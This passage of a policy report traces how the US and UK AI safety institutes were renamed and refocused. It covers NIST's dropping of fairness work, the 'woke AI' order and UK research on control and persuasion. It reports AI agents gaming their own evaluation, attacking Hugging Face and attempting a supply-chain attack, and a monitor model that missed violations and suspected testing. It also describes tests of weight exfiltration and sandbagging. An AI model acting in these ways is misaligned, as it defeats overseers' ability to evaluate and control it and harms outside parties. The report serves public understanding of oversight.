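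The first is to develop guidelines and best practices for the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards. The center's guidelines had always been voluntary, but their subject is now narrower. In its draft on misuse, NIST intended them to improve the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of powerful models, and Lutnick kept only security. It's hard to see where the center's guidance on labelling AI-generated images would now fit.

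The center is also to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. Again, the method is the same but the list of subjects is shorter. Lutnick named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, the first three subjects in Biden's memorandum. He left out the others, which Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists as system autonomy, human rights, civil rights and civil liberties. System autonomy, an AI system's ability to act without human direction, is the item on Biden's list most closely connected to loss of control. Lutnick also didn't mention testing models before their release, the main attraction of the earlier agreements, though he didn't rule it out.

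Lutnick wrote that these tests would focus on "demonstrable risks", but did not define the phrase. It could be read as a demand for evidence, which few scientists would object to. It need not exclude autonomy, since British testers had already measured how long a software task a model could finish unsupervised. The phrase is more of an obstacle to work on dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate, such as how a much more capable model might behave, and a testing body that waits for a demonstration may start too late. Still, Lutnick introduced his three examples with "such as", so the list is open, and the center's taskforce with other agencies already covered a wider range of subjects, as MeriTalk reported in 2024.

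The third task Lutnick gave the center, which is mostly new, is to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. Comparing what models can do takes much the same skills as testing them for dangers, but measuring how many people use Chinese models is closer to market research. Under this task, the popularity of a Chinese model could concern officials even if the model were harmless.

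The same is true of the fourth, which is to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets whoever planted it make a system misbehave when they choose. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for everyone except the staff of one government agency. Testing for backdoors is sensible, particularly in models that anyone can download and build into their own products.

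But the phrase about covert behaviour appears nowhere else in the statement. Lutnick promised to find "vulnerabilities and threats" in American and foreign systems, so American models are not exempt from testing, but they are not among the systems he expected to behave deceptively. Biden's order had treated deception as a danger in any sufficiently powerful model, whoever made it. If a Chinese company plants a backdoor, that is an ordinary security problem with a culprit who intends harm. Lutnick did not mention loss of control, which is the problem when a model deceives the company that built it.

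The center may still work on loss of control, although Lutnick left it out. A model that escaped its operators could easily threaten national security, so the subject would fit under the second task. But a company that did not want such tests could fairly say that nobody had asked for them. The British government had adopted the language of security in February and kept loss of control in the remit, so that language did not require Lutnick to omit it.

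Coordination with other agencies, the task that most resembles national defence, changed the least from Biden's institute. Lutnick said the center would work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The three departments already belonged to the institute's taskforce, and NIST had said when the taskforce launched that it expected more agencies to join.

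Finally, the center is to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. This is the sharpest break with the earlier remit. The Biden administration also wanted to influence foreign rules. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, said in 2024 that the rules for AI should come from societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust". But she expected to achieve this through scientific cooperation with other countries' institutes, and she did not ask the institute to oppose regulation.

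The last task could also conflict with the second. If the center found that an American model could help someone make a chemical weapon, a foreign government might cite the finding as a reason to regulate that model. The center might then have to argue against a rule that its own tests supported. Lutnick told it to oppose only regulation that was burdensome and unnecessary. People could reasonably disagree about which rules fit that description, but those deciding would work for a department whose job is to promote American companies.

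Several of the additions resemble proposals that OpenAI (2025) sent to the White House in March. The company suggested "reimagining" the center as a single "front door" to the federal government, on a purely voluntary basis. It wanted the government to compare American AI with that of competitors and adversaries, and to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". It also asked for protection from state AI laws, which Lutnick did not include in the center's tasks. Commerce may not have taken the ideas from OpenAI, since many people in Washington were worried about Chinese AI after DeepSeek's success that winter and could have reached them independently.

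### "Censorship and regulations"

Lutnick's written reason for the change differed from the one he gave at dinner. He wrote that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

As a description of the center, Lutnick's statement is wrong about regulation, because the center had no power to regulate anyone and had imposed no limits for him to lift.

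He may have been thinking of rules elsewhere in the government. Biden's reporting requirement was a mild regulation imposed in the name of national security, but Trump had already ended it in January. The Commerce Department also restricted exports of advanced chips, which limited American companies, and OpenAI had asked the administration to loosen those rules. But a different part of the department ran them, and renaming a testing center would not change them.

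It is harder to tell what Lutnick meant by censorship, because he gave no example. The center's work closest to questions of speech was its voluntary guidance on synthetic content, but it had not presented that guidance as national security. Its national-security work was about weapons and hacking. It would be strange if Lutnick meant the government's tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests, because he kept them. A critic might still call those tests a kind of censorship, on the grounds that they push companies to build models that refuse more.

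Having freed innovators from "these standards", Lutnick promised in the next sentence that their systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvão's *From Safety to Secure Innovation* calls the language "somewhat contradictory". Lutnick may have been telling Republicans, many of whom associated AI safety with censorship, that the center was now on their side. That is a guess, but it would explain why he criticised the old institute so harshly while keeping so much of its work. Another possible reading, that companies would follow good standards voluntarily instead of obeying bad ones, is less convincing because the center had been offering voluntary standards all along.

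### A continued mission or a change of priorities?

The department did not immediately answer when CIO Dive asked how the new center differed from the old institute. Outsiders had to infer the differences from the list of tasks, and they came to different conclusions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, took much the same relaxed view of this renaming as of the British one. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson pointed to the work on vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of both foreign and domestic models. In February he had called the threatened dismissals "a gift to China", and the center's survival was a success for people like him who had lobbied to keep it. He also had a reason to stress continuity,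 since groups that want an administration to fund a body usually avoid accusing it of ruining that body. But the second and fifth tasks support what he said. Trade groups were also pleased. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies, praised the continued emphasis on voluntary testing.

Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, became more critical over the following month. On 4 June he thought the change might be a positive step because he had long favoured standards that government and industry develop together. He mainly worried that security covers technical and operational matters, while safety can also cover the effects of AI on society. He ended by asking whether security would be enough.

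By July, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka's *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (2025) described a shift from reducing long-term risks to "accelerationism", the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. They supported this with an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the administration's forthcoming AI plan. About 41 per cent of submissions from large technology companies favoured acceleration, while nearly 94 per cent of those from civil society groups focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety. They concluded from the analysis that the public overwhelmingly prioritised fairness, accountability and safety.

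The comments are limited evidence of what the public thinks about the center, because people who write to the White House about AI policy are not a representative sample and they were commenting on a general plan. The argument about priorities rests instead on Lutnick's statement, in which he added work on foreign competition and foreign regulation and removed autonomy and civil rights from the list of things to test.

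Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research organisation that studies technology's social effects, was more worried about whom the center would listen to. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) contrasted its role as industry's point of contact with the old institute's aim of also working with universities and civil society. She overstated the novelty of that role, given Biden's memorandum, but she was right that the new statement leaves out universities and civil society. Lutnick mentioned only companies, evaluators and government agencies. Oduro also thought it would be naive to pretend that the old institute had never served American dominance.

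Carson's account is accurate for the testing of weapons and cyber risks, which looked likely to continue much as before, but Carvão's better describes the remit as a whole. Half of the tasks are largely new, and they concern America's position against its rivals and foreign regulators more than the harm AI might do. The list does not show how the center would divide its time among the tasks, which depended partly on money. The administration was proposing deep cuts at NIST, although according to MacKenzie its budget outline would maintain funding for AI research.

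The two sides agreed that the center needed support from Congress. Carson wanted lawmakers to give it enough resources and authority, and Carvão wanted Congress to fund it permanently and write its mission into law. Without such a law, a commerce secretary could change the mission through a press release, as Lutnick had just done.

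## How bias and content harms left the US program

In March 2025, before Lutnick announced the center's new name, NIST rewrote the terms of the institute's consortium and removed fairness from its plans for working with outsiders. Consortium members sign a joint research contract under which they contribute expertise, data or models and work with NIST's scientists.

### The consortium agreement

The original terms were broad. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the notice that invited organisations to join, listed 17 kinds of expertise the agency wanted, including AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. One of the consortium's nine tasks was to develop guidance and tools for authenticating digital content, which would help people tell a real video from a fake.

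A reporter obtained a copy of the new text. According to the Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025), NIST had removed mentions of safety, responsible AI and fairness, and told scientists to focus on "reducing ideological bias" in a way that would "enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) describes this as Trump's directive against ideological bias beginning to reach government scientists and their partners, at an agency that had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics.

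It is hard to tell how much work this stopped. A year later, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members could still study discrimination at their own companies and universities, but they had lost a government partner that had asked for the work.

The administration objected to more than the word "fairness". In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that Biden's AI policies had promoted "social divisions and redistribution in the name of equity". When the Associated Press asked what he meant, the administration cited, among other examples, a sentence from a Biden-era research strategy that warned that AI without proper controls can amplify "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". The same sentence appears in NIST's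 risk framework, which the White House set out to change next.

### The risk framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST wrote it at the direction of Congress, over 18 months and with more than 240 outside organisations. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that followed it for a lending model would put someone in charge, work out who the model could affect, test how often it made mistakes about those people, and fix the model or stop using it. NIST also listed the properties of trustworthy AI systems, which include being safe, secure and fair "with their harmful biases managed".

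On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The law firm Paul Hastings lists this instruction among the plan's measures to protect free speech and American values.

The most obvious target is Govern 3, where NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. Deleting it would affect NIST's advice on who does the testing more than its advice on what to test. The instruction doesn't mention fairness or harmful bias, so NIST could follow it exactly and still tell the bank to compare error rates. But a NIST official who had heard Kratsios talk about equity might reasonably conclude that the White House wanted more than the instruction said.

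As of early December 2026, more than sixteen months later, NIST had apparently not published a revised framework. In August it still described a new version as "in progress", and the AI updates it listed on 5 December did not include one. Govern 3 was still on its website in July. NIST had also continued to build on the old text, releasing a concept note in April for a supplement on critical infrastructure.

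NIST has not explained the delay. Removing three topics should not take a year, so NIST staff may be rewriting more than the White House asked for, or they may not consider the job urgent. The best-known American guidance on AI risk still covers harmful bias, although companies that rely on it have known since 2025 that NIST is due to remove parts of it.

### The procurement order

Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on the day the plan came out. The order restricts which large language models (the systems behind chatbots) federal agencies may buy, so it binds companies only if they want to sell to the government. At the signing, Trump said the government would deal only with AI that pursues "truth, fairness and strict impartiality", according to Michigan Public (2025). He meant fairness between political views, whereas NIST's 2023 framework had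 used the word to mean freedom from harmful bias.

Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) quotes two requirements Trump set for models. "Truth-seeking" models put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means models are nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

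The last condition makes the order narrower than its title suggests. An agency could still ask a model to argue for one side of a debate, and a developer could disclose a slant instead of removing it. Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget and allowed for technical limitations and for exceptions in national security systems, according to a summary of the White House's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*. The guidance that the office issued in December 2025 used the word "woke" only when naming the order, and Axios found that it read more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts.

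In the order, Trump named DEI as the main example of a harmful ideology and objected to concepts including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". People who test AI for discrimination often use both terms to explain what they find. A developer who reduced a model's racial stereotypes could therefore worry that an official would see the change as ideological.

The best-known example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, which the White House criticised in *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet on the order. The Associated Press describes what seems to be the same case, Google's Gemini. Google's own research had found that its image generator favoured men and lighter-skinned faces when asked to show people in various professions. The company added guardrails to correct this but overdid it,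 so that a request for the founding fathers produced men in eighteenth-century dress who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. Google apologised and temporarily withdrew the feature. Both the original bias and the overcorrection were errors that a good test would have caught.

### Measuring discrimination and measuring slant

The two kinds of bias call for different tests. The figures in the two examples below are invented.

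Suppose a police force wants to buy a face-matching system. A tester runs it on 1,000 pairs of photographs from group A and 1,000 from group B, each pair showing two different people. The system wrongly declares a match for 10 pairs from group A (1 per cent) and 50 from group B (5 per cent). With samples of this size, luck alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about one and a half percentage points. The gap here is four points, so the system is almost certainly worse for group B. An innocent member of group B is five times as likely as one of group A to be matched with someone else's photograph.

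The tester had to make choices, such as which groups to compare and which kind of mistake to count, and somebody has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. But judging whether two photographs show the same person doesn't require a political opinion.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a chatbot favours one of two parties, X and Y. A tester writes 200 pairs of requests that are identical except for the party, such as "write a short essay in favour of X's tax policy" and the same for Y. The chatbot writes 190 of the essays for X (95 per cent) and 150 of those for Y (75 per cent). This gap of 20 points is much larger than the one in the photograph test.

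A reviewer then objects to 40 of the pairs because the essay for Y would have to present as fact something the reviewer thinks is false, while the essay for X would not. The chatbot wrote all 40 of these essays for X and refused all 40 for Y. Without those pairs, it wrote 150 out of 160 essays for each party, so the gap is zero. The chatbot is therefore heavily slanted if the 40 pairs were fair comparisons and even-handed if they were not, and someone has to rule on the disputed facts to decide which.

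Trump's two requirements can conflict in these cases. A truth-seeking chatbot should refuse to assert something false, but if it refuses one party more often than the other, it will look partisan. Truth can take priority when people agree on the facts. When they don't, the agency buying the chatbot has to take a side or leave the question out of the test.

Some tests for discrimination also lack an agreed right answer. The Associated Press cites a study in which popular image generators, asked for a picture of a surgeon, drew a white man about 98 per cent of the time. The real share of surgeons who are white men is far lower, even though the profession is heavily male. But people disagree about whether a generator should match the profession as it is or show a more even mix, and measurement cannot settle the question. A political test, meanwhile, can be limited to questions with settled answers,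 such as who won an election.

After replacing fairness with ideological bias, the US government was still judging what models say. Testing for either one requires officials to choose the questions, decide what counts as a good answer and act on the score. If anything, testing for ideological bias requires more political judgement. The US center later scored Chinese models for the political narratives in their answers. The British government avoided this inconsistency by telling its institute not to work on either bias or freedom of speech.

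An agency could reduce the problem by examining how a developer built a model instead of grading its answers, since Trump's ban covers only judgements that developers encode intentionally. But intentions are hard to prove, and an official who suspected a model of hidden slant would probably look at its answers first.

### The arguments on each side

The administration's case begins with free speech. Its supporters believed Biden's officials had used the language of safety and equity to make companies suppress lawful opinions. In March 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed 15 technology companies, and its Republican chair, Jim Jordan, said he wanted to know whether the government had "coerced or colluded with" them. On this view, a federal guide that lists misinformation as a risk lets the government pressure companies without passing a law. NIST's framework is voluntary, but a company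 that hopes for federal contracts may not feel free to ignore it.

The neutrality argument is stronger, and it holds whether or not anyone colluded. Millions of people now ask chatbots about history, medicine and politics, and a slant that a developer adds on purpose could mislead them without their noticing. Government staff who rely on such a model could pass the slant on to the public. A buyer can reasonably ask for accurate answers. Trump's exception for slants that users can see suggests he was mainly concerned about hidden ones.

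Competitiveness is the least developed part of the case. NIST put the word into the consortium's terms, and the White House wanted the consortium to promote the development of AI. Dropping fairness work might save companies some time and money, but it could also lose them customers. Google adopted a skin-tone scale by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk to make its image tools work better for darker-skinned people, and Monk told the Associated Press that consumers had responded very positively. He thought the commercial need to serve India, China and Africa would partly protect such work, but expected that funding for new projects could fall.

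The critics' main worry is discrimination that nobody detects. If a model wrongly denies someone a loan, that person sees only their own refusal, and a tester has to compare thousands of cases to find the pattern. Government scientists did this kind of testing in 2019, during Trump's first term, and concluded that facial recognition performed unevenly by race, gender and age. The Associated Press also reports that police in American cities had wrongfully arrested Black men after false matches, and that a study had found self-driving technology worse at detecting darker-skinned pedestrians. Failing to detect a pedestrian is a safety problem, so at least some of what NIST removed as "fairness" also concerned safety.

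EFF, an American digital rights group, argued that the Action Plan targets measures against racist and sexist output, and that the order pushes companies to make their models conform to the administration's ideology. The think tank Brookings said the policy sounded like top-down censorship, which Trump had accused others of. A writer for Tech Policy Press accepted that every administration brings its own priorities to AI, but objected to removing technical foundations from federal policy. This last criticism is the more careful one, because a face-matching system's error rate stays the same even if voters reasonably choose a government that cares less about equity.

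Others doubted that the policy could work. FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models in new Trump plan* reported confusion over who would decide what counted as ideological bias, and quoted one expert who called the emphasis on it the plan's "biggest error". An article on the website of FIPA, a Canadian information rights group, reported that Jim Secreto, a former deputy chief of staff to Gina Raimondo, expected companies to find the order extremely difficult to follow because models absorb the contradictions and biases of human language. His point also applies to discrimination, which comes partly from the training data too.

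The administration was less consistent on deepfakes. The White House told NIST to stop referring to misinformation, but in the same plan it warned that people could use malicious deepfakes as fabricated evidence in court, as Paul Hastings notes. To tell whether a recording is real, judges depend on the kind of authentication tools that NIST had asked the consortium to develop in 2023. The administration seems to have remained concerned about fake content where there is a clear victim or a crime, much as the British government did.

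Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for a time under Biden, thought the two sides agreed more than they seemed to. She told the Associated Press that anyone who calls AI ideologically biased has accepted that algorithmic bias is a problem, but she did not expect the two sides to work together. The Gemini case supports her on the science, since a laboratory that could measure both kinds of error would be more useful than one that could measure only one.

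### The consortium's return

NIST revived the consortium on 29 May 2026 as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which the Action Plan had recommended. In 2023 the agency wanted measurements to promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The new notice (NIST, 2026) replaces that phrase with "the development and use of AI".

In practice, less changed than this suggests. NIST said in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that much of the earlier work would continue and that it expected activities to resume "in earnest" in August. Four of the six task groups it set up deal with draft standards for testing, risk assessment tools, evaluation methods, and templates for documenting AI systems. A fifth restarts the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security. None of the six has digital content authentication as its stated subject.

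The remaining group is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), and NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The group will look for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST thus listed misinformation as a research problem ten months after the White House told it to take misinformation out of the risk framework. The purpose of this work, however, is to let intelligence analysts rely on language models, and NIST did not mention discrimination against members of the public.

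By October 2026, NIST had cut its list of desired expertise from 17 items to 11. The list no longer included safety, fairness, responsible AI, trustworthy AI, red-teaming or the study of AI in its social setting. The only new subject was security vulnerabilities. Ideological bias was not on the list, although the members' agreement may still mention it.

Outsiders will find it hard to check what the groups do about either kind of bias. NIST promised the full list of activities only to members, and it says the new agreement limits members to one approved description of the consortium. Members may repost NIST's announcements but must send NIST any planned opinion article for clearance.

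## What the UK institute worked on after the change of name

The UK institute publishes much more about its work than the American consortium does, so outsiders can check Kyle's promise that the work would not change. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* came out in May 2025, less than three months after the renaming, and describes the institute's plans area by area. Some of the work is too sensitive to publish, so any comparison with earlier years is incomplete, especially on weapons.

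### The research agenda of May 2025

The agenda covers six kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy: alignment, control, and safeguards against misuse. Control means restricting and monitoring an AI system so that it can't do serious harm even if its goals are wrong.

| Area in May 2025 | Nearest equivalent before the renaming | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Tests of hacking skills | Grew |
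| Dual-use science | Tests in chemistry and biology | New label, details withheld |
| Criminal misuse | Cybercrime, as one of several dual-use dangers | New team, more kinds of crime |
| Autonomous systems | Loss of control | New label, more tests |
| Societal resilience | Societal impacts | New programme, without bias |
| Human influence | Manipulation and psychological effects | Continued |
| Safeguards | Attempts to get around models' refusals | Grew |
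| Alignment and control | Written arguments about the safety of future systems | Became research programmes of their own |

The institute expanded its work on hacking. In 2024 its staff mostly gave models short puzzles. A year later they had more than 80 automated tests, and specialists in AI and cybersecurity also questioned models by hand to see how much help a skilled attacker could get from them. The institute planned to build cyber ranges, which are imitation company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. By May 2026 two models had completed one of these attacks from start to finish, according to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its blog posts since February 2024.

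The criminal misuse team was the new one Kyle had announced. Its staff and people elsewhere in government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without the auditors noticing. They reworded the requests many times and put them to various models. Another model sorted the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The test was basic because it used single text questions and measured only whether a model would comply. In early 2026 the institute published a fuller method built around three complex cases of fraud and cybercrime.

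The government had emphasised child sexual abuse in its February announcement, but in May the institute still called it an "emerging area" that it was exploring. The institute published its approach to the problem in December 2025.

The institute kept working on loss of control under the heading of autonomous systems. The team used methods from nuclear power and aviation to trace how a failure might happen. It also built 50 tasks to test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one task, a system has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without being detected by another model. The researchers planned further tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in a test to hide what it can do.

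The institute defined this area as misuse that escalates out of control, or systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight. It may have put misuse first as a concession to the new name, since nearly all the planned tests concern the second problem.

Societal resilience, which the AI Security Institute called a "new research activity for 2025", was only partly new, because ministers had made societal impacts one of the institute's four areas in 2023. The new team planned to study how far people rely on AI, what happens when many AI agents interact in a market, and how AI affects jobs, critical infrastructure and the spread of generated content. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had worried in February that nobody would look at jobs. A year later the AI Security Institute and the government's new Future of Work Unit ran a pilot study of how much AI models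 raise workers' productivity.

Bias did disappear from the agenda, which does not mention discrimination or fairness either. Yet the resilience team meant to concentrate on places where people cannot control or consent to the AI they encounter, and discrimination is one of the more obvious things to look for there.

But the institute had published little about bias before the renaming. None of the blog posts it lists from the previous year is on the subject, which supports Kyle's account of its work. Its scheme offering outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 to study AI's wider effects on society survived the renaming. The institute announced 20 winners in April 2025, under the title "Strengthening AI resilience".

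### Persuasion, alignment and monitoring

Much of the institute's later research is hard to class as security work if security means protection against people who intend harm. On 4 December 2025 its researchers published a study in *Science* of how AI models change people's political opinions. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 language models about more than 700 political issues. The researchers measured how far opinions moved and checked the models' factual claims. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to use particular techniques, increased its persuasiveness more than using a larger model or tailoring the arguments to the person. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

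A hostile state could use such a model for propaganda, so the study has some bearing on national security. The findings also apply to a political party or a company selling vitamins. The researchers had to decide which political claims were true, which brought the institute close to misinformation, a subject Kyle had avoided. The institute had already reported in September 2025 on another large study, on whether chatbots inform or misinform voters.

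Other work by the human influence team had less to do with security in the ordinary sense. In one experiment, one player acts as a detective and tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with them. The second player is instructed either to tell the truth or to lie, and either player can be an AI model. The institute wanted to learn how well models can deceive people and read their intentions. In 2026 the team also studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

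The institute gave security reasons for some of this. It described deception as one of the steps that lead to loss of control, and it expected the team's expertise to help with scams that trick people into giving away passwords. These connections are real, but the agenda also covers one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots and whether chatbots' relationship advice improves people's wellbeing. This is safety work in the older, broader sense, because it aims to protect people from chatbots that nobody designed to hurt them.

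The institute's alignment research also grew, though it was even further from the work the new name suggested. The institute's own team wanted to find ways to guarantee that AI systems are honest, including systems much more capable than people. Part of its method was to look for mathematical proofs that a system must have a certain property if its training runs to completion, and then for evidence that real training gets that far.

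In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a grant programme it runs with a coalition of partners. The programme's total funding had reached £27 million, nearly 60 times what the government gave out in the fairness competition that Kyle had mentioned to Parliament. Some of the £27 million came from the partners, so the gap in the government's own spending is smaller, but it still shows a clear difference in priority.

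The institute also studied whether people will still be able to see what AI systems are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch bad behaviour. In May 2026 the institute published a report on how this kind of oversight could break down. In July it described its attempts to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. In November its directors wrote to the prime minister to warn that new models increasingly solved complex tasks without writing out their reasoning, according to ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

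In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened the security of its tests, and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). The incident was a security problem for the targets, but its cause was a failure of alignment and control, because the testers had not told the model to attack them.

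Hacking still took up more of the institute's public work than any other danger. By a rough count, about a dozen of its some 40 blog posts between January and October 2026 were mainly about cyber capabilities or cybercrime, and the human influence team had two. Blog posts are a poor measure of effort, particularly for a body that keeps its most sensitive work secret. The emphasis also had an obvious cause besides the new name. New models were becoming able to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise, as ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that April in *AI cyber threats*.

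### Money and leadership

The AI Security Institute's resources did not shrink after the renaming. Besides the institute's £66 million a year, its *About* page lists over £15 million for grants and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

By the end of November 2026, ministers had also set aside £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The government has not said how it will divide the money, so most of it could go to defences that have little to do with the institute.

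The institute's leadership changed more than its budget. By December 2025 the director was Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His appointment fitted the new emphasis on national security, though the chief scientist and research director came from AI companies and Oxford University. Henry de Zoete had replaced Beaumont by September 2026.

That month Jade Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI, so the institute lost both its senior technologist and a direct link to the prime minister's office. She continued to advise the government on AI safety and security.

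The institute was well connected to ministers, but MPs had more trouble getting its attention and fewer ways to find out what it was doing. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for confirmation.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. Burnham read parts of their letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day and published all four pages that afternoon.

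The directors were most concerned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) says Anthropic had reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If this continues, AI systems could eventually build better ones with no human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The directors thought AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this belief "highly uncertain".

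They also thought the existing remedies were inadequate. They knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. One common proposal is to have AI models monitor one another. The institute tested this by having OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra review records of another model's behaviour. It missed 19 per cent of known safety violations, and 51 per cent when it was also shown the other model's written reasoning. Since it did worse even though it had more information, adding more AI monitors may not solve the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

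Downing Street presented the letter as a briefing on growing risks. Burnham responded by proposing four principles, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026): humans should be able to control AI, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve good purposes. He suggested that some of those experts might work inside the AI companies. He also offered the institute's help to other countries and promised that it would publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

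In February 2025, journalists reported that the institute was turning away from the danger of AI escaping human control. Less than two years later, its directors gave their most prominent public warning about that danger, and the prime minister acted on it.

### Powers and access

The institute still had no legal power to examine a model. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, and Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that Burnham should deliver them. The campaign group ControlAI pointed out that the government had also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing.

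Two events in 2026 strengthened the case for legal powers. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated to manipulate their own evaluation, and some 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter published by UK Parliament, Chi Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute, which had no means of compelling the company to do so. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

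The argument for staying voluntary is that the institute gets more from companies as a partner than it would as a regulator. The institute tested early versions of the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers have given the institute deep access to their systems. The institute says close collaboration gives it privileged access to how companies develop their models and lets it support their decisions about safety. A company that feared a fine might hand over what the law required and have its lawyers check everything else. The institute's staff would then learn less about weaknesses the company had not yet fixed.

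This is a reasonable worry about the deepest kind of access, but a weaker argument against a legal minimum. Parliament could require developers to submit their most capable models before release, as Labour's delayed bill would have done, and leave the rest voluntary. Some companies might become less helpful in return, and nobody knows how many because Britain has not tried it. But the voluntary system already fails whenever a company declines to take part, and an outside test may matter most in those cases.

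Even that law might come too late because, as ai-monitor stresses, companies use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them. A model that helps build its successor, or breaks out of a test, can cause trouble long before its release. The institute would therefore need access during development, when it currently depends most on companies' goodwill.

ControlAI wants a regulator that would license developers and prohibit dangerous capabilities such as autonomous self-improvement. A guest commentator for RUSI, a defence think tank, went further and called for Britain to ban the development of superintelligence, arguing that the institute's voluntary testing cannot protect the country from it. Licensing would change the institute's job, because it has always refused to certify models as safe. The institute would also find it difficult to license models honestly while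 its directors say that nobody knows how to make a model behave reliably, though supporters of a ban would see this as a good reason to refuse the licences.

Burnham had not chosen any of these options by the end of November. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they remained free to decline.

### How far the promise held

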